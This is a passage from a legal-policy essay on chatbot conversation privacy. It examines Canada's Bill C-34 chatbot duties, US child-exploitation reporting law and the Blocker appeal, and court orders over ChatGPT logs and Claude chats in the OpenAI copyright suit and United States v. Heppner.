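| Offline model on a laptop | No | The software may be | Outside the bill |
| Local model with web search | Only the searches | The software may be | Probably outside, but the wording is unclear |
| Home server shared with friends | Yes | Probably not, if it needs a password | Probably outside |
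| Small public site serving an open-weight model | Yes | Yes | A chatbot service, but unregulated unless cabinet designates it |
| ChatGPT | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly regulated |

The internet condition excludes the offline laptop. The public-access condition is a weaker ground for excluding it than it seems, because anyone in Canada can download LM Studio, which makes a model available to the person using it. Google also offers Gemma's weights on public websites, but a file of weights does not communicate with anyone until somebody runs it.

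Web search makes the internet condition harder to apply. If "communicates" refers to the conversation with the user, a local model with web search does not meet the condition, because the conversation stays on the laptop. If any internet traffic counts, the model meets it whenever it sends a search query. The rest of the definition concerns how a system interacts with its user, which favours the narrower reading, but the text does not rule out the broader one.

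The broader reading would make little difference to the laptop's owner, who would at most be running a service with one user, but it could matter a great deal to a software company. Section 2 defines an operator only as a person who operates a regulated service "through any means", and section 7 lets cabinet decide how to count users. If cabinet treated everyone who had installed a popular local application as a user of one service, the company that made it might become the operator of a large chatbot service, even though it never receives the conversations. That seems unlikely, and Parliament could rule it out by specifying that the conversation itself has to travel over the internet.

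Friends who connect to a home server from their own homes converse with the model over the internet, so the question is whether the server is publicly accessible. If it requires a password, it probably isn't. ChatGPT also requires a login for many features, but anyone can open an account, whereas only the home server's owner can let a friend in. An employer's server for its own staff would not be covered for the same reason. The position of someone who owns an exposed Ollama server is less clear. Strangers can reach the server, but the owner never meant to offer it to them. It is debatable whether he has "made" the model available to the public, and whether a bare programming interface is a website or an application.

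The small public site meets every condition and is a chatbot service from its first day. Its owner has no duties towards users unless cabinet designates the site, but section 9 requires him to give the new Digital Safety Commission information about his user numbers on request. If he refuses, the maximum penalty, for an individual or a company, is $10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Commission would have to consider his ability to pay, so a hobbyist's penalty would probably be far lower. If the site sends its prompts to another company for inference, as Duck.ai does with Tinfoil, it's unclear who the operator is, because both companies could be said to operate the service through some means.

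ChatGPT is the easy case. A user threshold high enough to miss it would leave the chatbot division with practically nothing to regulate.

The conditions do not depend on whether the operator can read the conversation. A large public service on sealed hardware would have the same duties as ChatGPT, and a company would have none for a private server, even if it read everything its employees typed there. Under the bill, a host's additional duties therefore depend mainly on whether it serves the public, and hardly at all on what it knows.

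### What a regulated operator must do

Several duties concern what the chatbot writes. Under section 49, the operator must take adequate measures to reduce the risk that its service communicates *harmful content*, a defined term with seven categories, including incitement to violence, terrorist content and the sexual victimisation of children. Section 53 requires adequate measures against harmful behaviour, such as posing as a human or a licensed professional, manipulating a user into an emotional attachment that may cut them off from other people, and encouraging suicide or serious violence. The Commission can add to the list. An operator could meet much of this through safe design.

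Under section 51, if a user expresses suicidal thoughts, an intention to self-harm or an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure someone, the service must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to crisis services. Those services must be appropriate, be available at that moment and let the user interact with a human being. If the man who wrote about his brother had made a clear threat, the chatbot would have had to stop advising him and direct him to a service such as a crisis line.

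Sections 49 and 53 require only that measures be "adequate", but section 51 omits that word. On its face, section 51 therefore puts a service in breach if it misses a real threat, although the operator would have a defence if it had exercised due diligence. The text also makes no exception for fiction, so software would have to distinguish a user's own intentions from those of a character in the user's novel.

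Section 51 requires the service to direct the user towards help, but it does not require the operator to pass the conversation to anyone. Hannaford (2026) overstates the duty by describing it as a requirement to refer such conversations to crisis services. Hannaford was writing for the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a legal advocacy group that wants Parliament to reject the bill.

Every regulated operator must also submit a digital safety plan to the Commission and publish a version of it. The plan covers the operator's assessment of the risks, its measures, and the indicators it uses to judge whether those measures work. It must also disclose the "criteria and processes, if any," by which the operator decides whether to notify the police about a risk of death or serious injury, along with the number of notifications and the agencies that received them. Because of the words "if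 any," an operator could comply by disclosing that it has no criteria.

This resembles what Geist proposed after the shooting, and in *Everything All At Once* he welcomes the government's choice of disclosure over compulsory reporting. The public might still learn less than he hopes. The published plan must leave out the circumstances of each notification and anything about notifications that could prejudice an investigation. The operator may also withhold technical information that it consistently treats as confidential, and a company could try to claim that this covers the finer details of its escalation rules.

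### Searching chats and telling the police

Under section 12, nothing in the Act requires an operator to search its service proactively for harmful content. This provision is weaker than the European ban on general monitoring duties because it limits only the duties under this Act. As an exception, regulations may require an operator to use technology to stop people uploading material that sexually victimises children. The exception applies to all regulated services, so it could cover images that users upload to a chatbot. The definition of such material includes some written descriptions, but it is unclear whether typing a prompt would count as uploading one.

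Section 11 contains a stronger protection. It exempts private messaging features, which let a user write to a limited number of people he has chosen, from the duties on social media services and other regulated online services. The section does not mention regulated chatbot services, and the definition would fit them badly even if it did, because a person talking to a chatbot is not writing to another user. The bill's duties therefore apply to words typed to a large public chatbot but not to the same words in a message to one friend on a social network.

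Before the bill appeared, Geist argued in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* that this would be a mistake. Normally only the user and the provider can see a prompt, so it doesn't pose the risk addressed by the government's earlier online harms bill, which was that content would spread to an audience. He thought chatbot exchanges were much closer to private messages than to public posts. The government could reply that a chatbot answers back, and that a friend who receives a threat in a private message can phone someone. That is a fair reason to regulate the chatbot's answers, but a weaker one for giving the user's own words less protection.

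The bill lets the operator decide whether to contact the police, but the Commission must issue guidelines under section 17 on when the operator should notify the RCMP, what information it should provide and how. The Commission must consult the RCMP and the Privacy Commissioner before issuing them. The guidelines will cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is lower than OpenAI's published standard of an imminent and credible risk, though the Commission could recommend notification in only some of the cases that meet the lower threshold.

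An operator would not commit a violation merely by ignoring the guidelines, because the penalties are for breaches of the Act, the regulations, orders and the like. A researcher quoted in Freezenet's *Canadian Government Considers Expanding Online Harms Bill to Include AI* argued in March that staff who find credible signs of imminent harm need a regulatory framework in place of "a discretionary corporate judgment call". Section 17 would give staff a framework but still leave the decision to their discretion.

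A court would probably find that the Commission cannot use regulations to make operators notify the police. Section 52 lets the Commission prescribe "any measures" to address situations in which a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and read literally, that could include notifying the police. But section 128 requires the minister to begin a review of the Act within three years and to recommend whether operators should have an obligation to notify the police. Parliament would be unlikely to ask for that recommendation if it thought it had already given the Commission the power to impose the obligation.

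Even voluntary notification raises a constitutional question. The Department of Justice's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's compatibility with the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, explains that a law authorising a search must intrude on privacy no more than is reasonably necessary. Hannaford objects that section 51 and the disclosure rules could give the police private chats for which they would otherwise need a warrant. He cites *R. v. Spencer* (2014), in which the Supreme Court of Canada required a warrant for an internet subscriber's details even where the provider was willing to hand them over. Police requested the information in that case, whereas a chatbot host would volunteer it. That difference matters less once a public body has told the host when it should do so.

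### Do the duties amount to monitoring?

Hannaford is right in his main argument, that a system cannot reliably identify every dangerous conversation without examining all of them. Section 12 protects users less than it appears to. It covers only searches for "harmful content", and an adult who tells a chatbot that he wants to die has not written anything in the seven categories. Someone who confides a plan for an attack may not have done so either, because content that incites violence must be able, in its context, to cause a person to act, and a private message to a chatbot has no human audience. So section 12 can relieve an operator of the need to search for harmful content, while section 51 still requires the operator's software to check each message for signs of a crisis.

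In practice, section 51 imposes a duty to monitor, but software can do all of the monitoring. A model has to process a message to answer it, and a developer can train it to recognise a threat and respond with a crisis line in the same step. No employee needs to read the message, and the host need not keep it afterwards. Defenders of the bill can reasonably say that this is closer to a car's seat-belt alarm than to a wiretap. Despite his earlier warnings, Geist calls the crisis duty and the rules on harmful behaviour reasonable "taken on their own terms", and he notes that California and New York have adopted similar ones. His two positions are consistent if what matters most is whether another person sees the conversation.

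The stronger worry is that companies will protect themselves by retaining, monitoring and disclosing more than the law requires, as Hannaford predicts. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* justifies regulation on the ground that voluntary action has not kept pace with online harms, and its penalties are meant to change companies' behaviour. Section 25 requires operators to keep the records needed to show compliance, and the safety plan must assess how effective the crisis measures are. A cautious company might decide that the best evidence is a store of real conversations with notes on how staff handled them. It could instead test its software on invented conversations and publish the error rates, which would reveal nothing about any user. The bill permits either approach and does not encourage the more private one.

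The bill limits what happens to stored chats in some respects. Social media services must preserve certain violent and terrorist content for a year after removing it, but chatbot services have no such duty. Researchers accredited by the Commission can request only data listed in an operator's inventory, and a chatbot operator's inventory excludes the conversations themselves. The Commission's inspectors, however, can demand documents without a warrant. Conversations that reach the Commission count as confidential only if it is satisfied that the operator had agreed with the user to keep them confidential, and even then it can disclose them in the public interest. A user's protection therefore depends partly on the operator's terms of service.

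The chatbot division lacks two safeguards. The central social media duty comes with a clause that operators need not limit users' expression unreasonably or disproportionately, but the chatbot duties have no equivalent. The Commission must consult the Privacy Commissioner before it makes rules on age checks or issues the police guidelines, but the bill does not specifically require this before the Commission regulates crisis measures. The Commission has a general duty to take privacy into account and to consult him as far as both think appropriate. The second omission is hard to explain, because the crisis measures are the part of the bill that involves examining private conversations, and it would be easy to fix.

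### The bill in committee

The House of Commons debated the bill for several days in October, then sent it to its heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November, according to *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026). Miller appeared on 1 December. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that, as of 5 December, one day of public testimony remained and the committee would turn to amendments in the new year. Miller told the members he was "open to amendments", but his party has a majority and can vote down any he opposes. If the bill passes, cabinet will decide when each part takes effect. One Conservative MP told the House that the government estimates the Commission would need 12 to 18 months or more to start operating.

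Debate over the bill has so far centred on the age limit and the definition of hatred, with little attention to chatbots, but some of the general proposals would still affect them. In his published testimony, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, Geist (2026) counted 50 key decisions that the bill leaves for later, 19 to cabinet and 31 to the Commission, including how large a chatbot service must be to be regulated. The digital rights group OpenMedia asked for a more independent Commission and for safety plans that protect users' rights (Schuler, *OpenMedia to CHPC*). Such a plan could make a chatbot company account for the conversations it wrongly interrupts.

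Most of the proposals specific to chatbots come from outside the committee. Ridder (2026), in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*, reports that Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, wants Ottawa to do more about sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter and agree with their users. The most detailed suggestions are in *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*, by the pseudonymous commentator arcanistzed. The bill lists factors for judging whether a social network's measures are adequate, including the network's size and its technical and financial capacity, but it has no such list for the chatbot measures in sections 49 and 53. arcanistzed would add one that also covers wrongful interruptions and how far the operator controls the underlying model. This would help the small public site if cabinet ever designated it, because its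 owner can change the instructions and filters around an open-weight model but probably can't afford to retrain the model.

arcanistzed also wants to replace or supplement "chatbot service" with a category of public AI systems that people might use through toys, robots, vehicles or operating systems, as well as websites and applications. The aim is sensible, since a talking toy may affect a child at least as much as a website does. But if Parliament dropped the internet condition to achieve it, the law could also cover a model that comes with a laptop and runs with the network off. Its maker could train the model to break off and show a helpline number, but could not count how often that happened or find out whether it had worked.

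## The Dropbox appeal: a duty to report without a duty to search

Canada's bill would let a chatbot operator decide whether to call the police, but American federal law already requires a host to report crimes involving the sexual exploitation of children when it learns of them on its service. The host has no duty to search for these crimes. The central issue in *United States v. Blocker*, a 2026 appeal about files stored on Dropbox, was what happens when a company chooses to search. The case did not involve a language model, but the same statute applies to companies that run them.

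### What Dropbox found

In 2018 Dropbox found child sexual abuse material in files that a customer, Adam Blocker, was sharing with others. It sent the files to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that receives such reports for the whole country, and NCMEC alerted the federal authorities. The FBI obtained a warrant to search Blocker's computers and online storage and found more. He pleaded guilty to two counts but reserved the right to argue on appeal that the trial court should have excluded the evidence. He is serving ten years. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, rejected his argument in *United States v. Blocker* on 5 May 2026.

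Blocker relied on the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that forbids unreasonable searches. It binds the government, not private parties. Under the *private-search doctrine*, the police may also re-examine what a private party has already found. In the leading case, *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), employees of a delivery company opened a damaged parcel, saw white powder and called a federal drugs agent, who looked inside. The agent needed no warrant because he learned nothing that the employees didn't already know. Judge Newsom wrote in the Eleventh Circuit's *United States v. Brillhart* (2026) that the doctrine lets officers "replicate and verify" the earlier search.

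Under the *state-agent doctrine*, a private party that searches on the government's behalf loses this freedom, and the Fourth Amendment applies to it much as it applies to the police. Blocker argued that Dropbox had been such an agent because of its agreement with NCMEC. Dropbox had promised to tell NCMEC about any abuse material it detected, and in exchange NCMEC had agreed to supply software to help detect it. NCMEC has a federal charter and receives public money, and the Tenth Circuit held in 2016 that it counts as part of the government. The Fifth Circuit disagrees, while the Seventh assumed for the sake of argument that the Tenth was right. In Blocker's view, the government had in effect searched his files without a warrant.

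Judge Easterbrook, writing for the court, doubted this. He noted that FedEx routinely reports illegal parcels to the drugs authorities, and courts still treat its searches as private. He thought Dropbox's motive might matter, because a company that searched to carry out a government programme might be a state agent, while one that enforced its own policy would not be. Dropbox said it had a business interest in keeping its platform safe, and Easterbrook found this believable, since customers might leave a service that distributes such files. But he did not decide the case on that ground.

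### Consent in the fine print

Blocker lost because he had accepted Dropbox's terms of service. The terms let the company examine files for illegal use and disclose them for any of five purposes, including to comply with the law and to protect any person from death or serious injury. Someone who consents to a search cannot complain later that there was no warrant, even if a police officer did the searching. Blocker objected that hardly anyone reads such terms, and that these stated only that Dropbox *may* look. Easterbrook conceded that few people read consumer contracts but did not think this changed the contracts' meaning. He also replied that "You may search my house" is consent whether or not the police ever come.

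Three other appeals courts, the Second, Fourth and Sixth Circuits, have refused to treat similar terms as a surrender of Fourth Amendment rights. In the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Lowers* (2026), a detective opened at least three Google Drive files that nobody at Google or NCMEC had opened. Google had warned users in its policy that it might analyse their content to detect illegal material. The court held that this warning reduced the user's expectation of privacy but did not end it, and compared the account to a filing cabinet. The legal scholar Orin Kerr takes the same side on The Volokh Conspiracy, arguing that a private contract can settle relations between a customer and a company but cannot define anyone's rights against the government.

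The two sides were answering slightly different questions. Blocker objected to Dropbox's own search, while Lowers objected to what a detective did afterwards with files that no employee had seen. A customer could consistently have agreed to let a company search their files without agreeing to let the police go further than the company did. Easterbrook still treated the conflict as real and thought the Supreme Court might have to resolve it.

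The Supreme Court has since held in *Chatrie v. United States*, by six votes to three, that police conducted a search when they obtained phone location records from Google, even though the company held the records, according to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026). Blocker's lawyer asked for time until 2 October to seek the Court's review. Hardwicke's *Application for an Extension of Time* (2026) argues that *Chatrie* addressed the substance of the disagreement over terms of service, because the justices considered Google's right of access at length and still found that the user had kept his privacy against the government. The government can answer that police demanded the records in *Chatrie*, whereas Dropbox volunteered the files. In the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *7th Circuit Cases for May and June*, a lawyer replying to a reader thought *Chatrie* could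 prove a "potential blockbuster" or could end up confined to phone location data.

The courts' disagreement matters to chatbot users. Under *Blocker*, a user of Ollama's cloud models has probably consented in advance to the safety disclosures that its privacy policy allows. In the Fourth Circuit, the same user could still insist that police get a warrant before reading anything that Ollama's staff had not read. Someone who runs the model on a laptop has not agreed to any such terms about the conversation.

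### The reporting duty, step by step

Section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code requires any "provider" to report once it obtains "actual knowledge" of facts that point to an apparent violation of certain laws. These laws originally concerned child pornography, a term that federal law limits to visual depictions. In 2024 Congress added the sex trafficking of children and the enticement of a child into sexual activity, according to the amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers* record. Enticement can consist entirely of words, so the duty now covers some text as well as images. The Fourth Circuit reads "apparent" broadly, to include material that looks unlawful but may turn out to be lawful.

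The provider must then send a report to NCMEC's CyberTipline "as soon as reasonably possible". It must identify itself and describe the facts, but it alone decides whether to include the user's name, internet address or files. It must also preserve the reported contents for a year after sending the report. NCMEC passes the report to the appropriate police force. Congress made reporting compulsory for apparent offences, but left it to the provider to decide whether to report someone who appears only to be planning an offence involving child pornography. Section 2258A would not have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge account, because a planned shooting is not among the listed offences.

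A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $850,000 for a first offence if it has at least 100 million monthly users, and up to $600,000 if it has fewer. For later offences, the maximums are $1 million and $850,000 respectively. Before 2024, the maximum was $150,000 for a first offence and $300,000 for later ones, regardless of the provider's size.

Under subsection (f), nothing in the section requires a provider to monitor any user or the content of any communication, or to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for violations. The D.C. Circuit quoted that phrase in *United States v. Johnson* (2026) when it described Google's scanning as voluntary. A provider can therefore lawfully choose not to search, in which case it will have little to report.

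### Which operators count as providers

Federal law defines a provider as either an *electronic communication service*, which lets users send or receive electronic communications, or a *remote computing service*, which offers computer storage or processing to the public over a network. Both definitions date from 1986.

A company that runs a public chatbot fits the second definition fairly well, since it processes its customers' text and usually stores it. It might argue that it sells answers rather than processing, but that seems weak, and the large AI companies file reports anyway. Unlike Canada's bill, section 2258A has no minimum number of users, so a hobbyist who opens a small chat site to the public probably becomes a provider immediately, though he only has to report what he learns of.

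A man who rents a server to talk to his own model is only a customer of the cloud company, which is the provider. The company would have to report abuse material it knew about, but it ordinarily doesn't know what its customers are doing unless somebody tells it. In 2025, Amazon received 676 notifications of possible abuse material from NCMEC and similar hotlines, across all its services. The man's own position changes if he lets the public use his model, because he is then offering processing to the public on rented hardware.

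An employer that runs a model only for its own staff does not serve the public, so it falls outside the second definition. The first has no such limit, and an ordinary company email system may well meet it, but it is unclear whether typing to a program counts as sending a "communication". The law that section 2258A replaced was easier to apply to employers because it covered both kinds of service only when offered "to the public" (OpenJurist, *42 USC 13032*). An employer that finds abuse material in its chat logs would be unwise to assume it has no duty to report it.

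The reporting duty does not apply to a person who runs a model alone at home, because he provides no service to anyone. Criminal law still applies to what he makes or keeps, and a separate Seventh Circuit appeal, *United States v. Anderegg*, concerns its limits inside the home.

### How many reports AI companies file

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC for the first half of 2026, 69% more than the 75,027 filed in the same months of 2025. The company may file several reports about one user or one image, so these figures are not counts of offenders. Some of the growth may come from more users or better detection.

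Anthropic (2026) gives a more useful breakdown of the 15,079 reports it filed in the first half of this year. In 12,614 of them, or 84%, software had matched a file to known abuse material. Another 2,018 came from a program that classifies images not already catalogued. Only 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or an immediate risk to a child, the categories in which the evidence is most likely to be text. Anthropic describes this scanning only for its own services, so the figures may provide little information about people who use its models through another company.

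The totals for the whole industry look far more alarming, and most people misread them at first. Reports marked as involving AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training data* (2026). For 2025, NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives 1.5 million, out of 21.3 million reports in total. But Amazon filed about 1.1 million of the 1.5 million after scanning pictures and videos from the public web that it planned to use for training, not anyone's conversations. Amazon's staff later found that 99.6% of its reports were false alarms. The company confirmed 4,376 and withdrew the other 1,093,671, which leaves roughly 400,000 AI-linked reports for the year.

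In the January *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn traced part of the confusion to the reporting form. It had a single "Generative AI" box, which companies ticked for anything from a newly generated image to a text prompt to an old photograph in training data. Journalists and senators had taken Amazon's early reports as evidence of a flood of AI-generated images, but none of those reports concerned such images. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) categorizes most of the remaining reports. More than 145,000 involved people using AI tools to alter abuse files, and over 30,000 involved attempts to generate such material from uploaded images and text prompts. About 3,000 concerned other abuse, such as grooming through chat. In another 133,000, the company had given too little information to show what role AI played.

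The Amazon episode also shows how the law can encourage companies to report too much. A company risks a large fine if it deliberately withholds a report, while a separate section protects it from most lawsuits over the reports it makes. Amazon told Bloomberg that it had deliberately set its software to flag too much. According to NCMEC, whose reply Pfefferkorn summarises, the reports contained neither the files nor their digital fingerprints, so its staff could not check them. Section 2258A allows reports to omit both. The episode supports the earlier worry that hosts facing penalties for missed threats would pass doubtful cases to the police.

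### Why Congress does not order searches

A host must report abuse material it finds but need not search for it, partly to protect privacy and, more practically, because of the state-agent doctrine. If Congress ordered every provider to scan every file, a provider that complied would be carrying out a government programme, and Easterbrook thought Dropbox might have been an agent of the state in that situation. Every scan would then be a government search, and the searches would cover millions of people the government had no reason to suspect. Defendants could ask courts to exclude what the scan found and the evidence that the police gathered because of it, so the law could lead to fewer convictions.

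Courts do not always exclude evidence after an unlawful search. The Fourth Circuit decided that the detective had violated Lowers's rights but allowed the evidence because too many events separated her search from what police eventually found. In *Johnson*, the D.C. Circuit assumed that a detective had needed a warrant but allowed the evidence because a magistrate judge had told him he did not. Courts might also allow evidence from police who relied in good faith on a new scanning law. Police could no longer rely on the law in good faith once a court struck it down, and by then thousands of prosecutions might depend on it.

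*Blocker* somewhat weakens this case for leaving searches optional. If accepting the terms of service amounts to consent, and consent excuses even a police search, it may not matter whether Dropbox was a state agent. Congress could then order scanning and rely on the companies' contracts for consent. Easterbrook wrote that the effect of such a contract does not depend on whether some part of government "has a view about what should happen". But Dropbox had chosen its own terms, and customers who disliked them could use another service. If the law required every provider to scan, a customer's agreement would be much harder to call voluntary.

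Critics can reply that companies already have little choice in practice about whether to search. NCMEC supplies them with software and lists of known files, the fines for failing to report have risen sharply, and a company that finds nothing can expect hard questions from Congress and the press. The Supreme Court has accepted that government pressure short of compulsion can be enough to bring a private search under the Fourth Amendment. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), it applied the amendment to drug tests that federal rules allowed railways to carry out but did not require, because the government had removed the legal obstacles and made clear that it wanted the tests done and the results shared.

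So far this argument has mostly failed for online services. The Eastern District of Wisconsin's *United States v. Braun* (2025) cites rulings from the Seventh and Tenth Circuits that companies searching their own platforms were not government agents. Companies also seem to have some choice about scanning. More than 2,000 are registered to report to NCMEC, but just over 300 filed anything in 2025, and only 78 had signed up for its list of known files by the end of that year. This is weak evidence, since some of the others may use different lists or have nothing to find, but such low numbers would be surprising if scanning were effectively compulsory. Congress could still turn companies into government agents without ordering any searches, for instance by making a valuable legal protection available only to companies that scan.

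### Matching a file and judging a sentence

Most of the reports in these cases began with *hash matching*. A program turns a file into a short string of characters, called a hash, and the company compares it with a list of hashes from files that people have already examined. NCMEC's analysts look at an image or video at least three times before they add its hash to the list they share. With an exact method, any change to a file changes its hash, so a match means that the file is almost certainly a copy of one that somebody has already examined. Looser methods also catch edited copies but make more mistakes, and Amazon's false alarms came from a loose setting.

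Courts disagree even about this fairly reliable method. When software has matched a file but no employee has opened it, the Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits let police open it without a warrant, reasoning that police will learn nothing important that the company did not already know. The Second, Fourth and Ninth require a warrant. The Second Circuit reasoned in *United States v. Maher* (2024) that Google's employees had looked at somebody else's copy of the file but never at Maher's. The D.C. Circuit avoided the question in *Johnson* because Google's video software also flags partial and slightly altered matches, and the judges knew of no court that had accepted an inexact match as a private search of the file.

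A new message to a chatbot has no earlier copy to compare it with. A company can train a *classifier*, a program that estimates how likely a text is to belong to some category, but it must then choose the score at which the program flags a message. Lowering that threshold catches more people who write carefully but also flags more innocent people. As with threats of violence, the meaning also depends on context that the company cannot see. So the company learns from a flag only that the text resembles others that people found alarming, not that this user has committed a crime. A score alone probably does not give a provider "actual knowledge" under section 2258A, though the score together with an employee's reading of the conversation might.

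The same weakness affects what the police may do next. Courts that accept hash matches rely on near certainty about the file's contents, which no text classifier offers. An officer who opens a flagged conversation may also learn much that the software never reported, such as the user's illness or the state of his marriage. But if an employee of the host has already read the conversation, the private-search doctrine probably allows the police to read the same passages without a warrant. A host that wants its reports to be useful therefore has a legal reason to have its staff read more of its users' private conversations, though users who care about privacy would usually prefer that only software read them.

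## Chat logs in court: what others can obtain from a host

The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, but many of those who want to read someone's chats are private parties. In a civil lawsuit they can use *discovery*, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant evidence. If a host is a party, that evidence can include the conversations of people who have nothing to do with the case, as happened to ChatGPT's users in a copyright suit in Manhattan. In a criminal case in the same court, the FBI had found a defendant's exchanges with Claude in his home, and prosecutors wanted to read them.

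### The order to keep deleted chats

The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI, arguing among other things that ChatGPT's answers reproduce their articles. They want real answers as evidence. In January 2025 they asked Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case, to stop OpenAI from deleting any. She refused to order "wholesale preservation", but asked whether OpenAI could set aside the chats that users had deleted, or make them anonymous. OpenAI was reluctant, citing its users' wishes and the privacy laws that let people have their data erased.

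By May, OpenAI still had not told Judge Wang whether it would keep these chats without a court order (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang, 2025). On 13 May she ordered the company to preserve and segregate all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider the order, arguing that it already kept tens of billions of conversations and that the deleted ones would add nothing. But if infringing users delete more often than others, the surviving chats will understate the infringement, however many there are. Wang had described such a user at the January hearing: someone who gets round the Times's paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete everything. "I mean, isn't that directly the problem?" she asked. She kept the order in place on 16 May but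 left open whether it was proportionate. On 26 June Sidney Stein, the district judge who reviews her rulings, upheld the order. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

The order covered everyone on the affected plans, most of whom presumably had other reasons for deleting chats. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) lists those plans as ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, along with the ordinary API, the interface through which other companies' software sends prompts. The order did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise or the university version, Edu. It also did not affect API customers with a *zero-retention* contract, because OpenAI does not store their prompts or answers and so had nothing to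 preserve. People who had deleted personal chats from the free version therefore had less privacy than a bank with such a contract.

The two sides later agreed to end the arrangement, and the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, released OpenAI from the general duty as of 26 September. OpenAI must still keep the data it had already preserved, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It must also keep preserving logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains that the publishers named, many of them apparently small news sites. OpenAI may therefore still have a copy of a chat that an American deleted in June 2025. The company says only a small, audited legal and security team can access it.

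### Twenty million conversations

The publishers also wanted a sample of the chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary way, and Wang ordered it to hand over 20 million of them with identifying details removed. OpenAI had proposed to search the sample and produce only conversations involving the publishers' work. In its objection of 24 November, OpenAI (2025) pointed out that the publishers themselves expected only 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample to support their claim of word-for-word copying:

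20,000,000 × 0.001% = 200 conversations

20,000,000 × 0.006% = 1,200 conversations

At least 19,998,800 of the conversations were irrelevant to that allegation. But the lawsuit also concerns whether ChatGPT's answers compete with or substitute for the publishers' articles. An answer could replace an article without quoting or naming it, so a search for the publishers' names would miss that answer.

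In a second objection in December, OpenAI called the disclosure "one of the largest transfers of private personal information ever ordered". Stein rejected both objections on 5 January 2026. He wrote that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the chats, as quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. According to the National Law Review, he relied on three safeguards: the sample was a small part of the whole, OpenAI would remove identifying information, and a protective order limited what the publishers could do with the material. He also distinguished an earlier case about wiretapped phone calls, because ChatGPT's users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to OpenAI.

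Removing names and phone numbers gives limited protection to someone who has described his life in detail. A long account of a quarrel with a brother over a family farm could identify the writer to anybody who knows the family. The protective order probably protects him more, since the publishers' lawyers and experts are unlikely to know the family and are barred from passing the text on. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026) reports that the publishers next asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting chats and to make it retrieve and share the deleted ones, which could number in the millions.

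### Why Heppner's chats with Claude were not privileged

Bradley Heppner, a finance executive, faced charges of defrauding a company's investors of more than $150 million. After he received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was a target, he used Claude to write reports on his defence strategy and the arguments he might make. His lawyers had not asked him to do this. When the FBI arrested him in November 2025, agents searched his home with a warrant and took papers and devices that included about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude.

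His lawyers claimed *attorney-client privilege*, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Judge Jed Rakoff rejected the claim on 10 February 2026. In his written reasons in *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), he first objected that Claude is not a lawyer, which he thought was enough to defeat the claim.

Rakoff also found that the exchanges were not confidential, based on Anthropic's privacy policy. Under the policy at the time, Anthropic collected users' prompts and Claude's answers, used them for training, and could disclose them to third parties, including "governmental regulatory authorities", even without a subpoena. He cited Stein's decision from the previous month to support the view that users have no substantial privacy interest in conversations they voluntarily disclose to a platform that retains them.

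The remaining question, whether Heppner had used Claude to obtain legal advice, was harder to decide. Claude disclaims giving legal advice, and Heppner had used it on his own initiative. Rakoff suggested that if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use it, Claude might have counted as their agent, as outside experts brought in by lawyers sometimes do. The documents did not become privileged when Heppner later sent them to his lawyers.

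The prosecutors had obtained nothing from Anthropic. The company's terms still weakened Heppner's claim over the copies in his house, because he had already shared their contents with a third party. Rakoff wrote that Heppner also gave up any privilege in confidential information from his lawyers when he typed it into Claude.

Several lawyers have criticised this part of the decision. An article on Lawfare argues that Rakoff treated the privacy policy as decisive, when courts already let firms keep privileged documents on a cloud vendor's servers if the vendor takes reasonable steps to keep them confidential. The law firm Steptoe finds the ruling hard to reconcile with privilege for email, since many email providers have similar terms. Another firm, Cahill, notes that Rakoff did not consider whether a user who opts out of training has a better claim to confidentiality. AI Law Wiki's *United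 States v Heppner* suggests that business versions of these tools, with promises of confidentiality, might also fare better. The comparison with email is persuasive on confidentiality, but an email to someone who is not a lawyer usually isn't privileged either, so Heppner would still have had to overcome the first objection.

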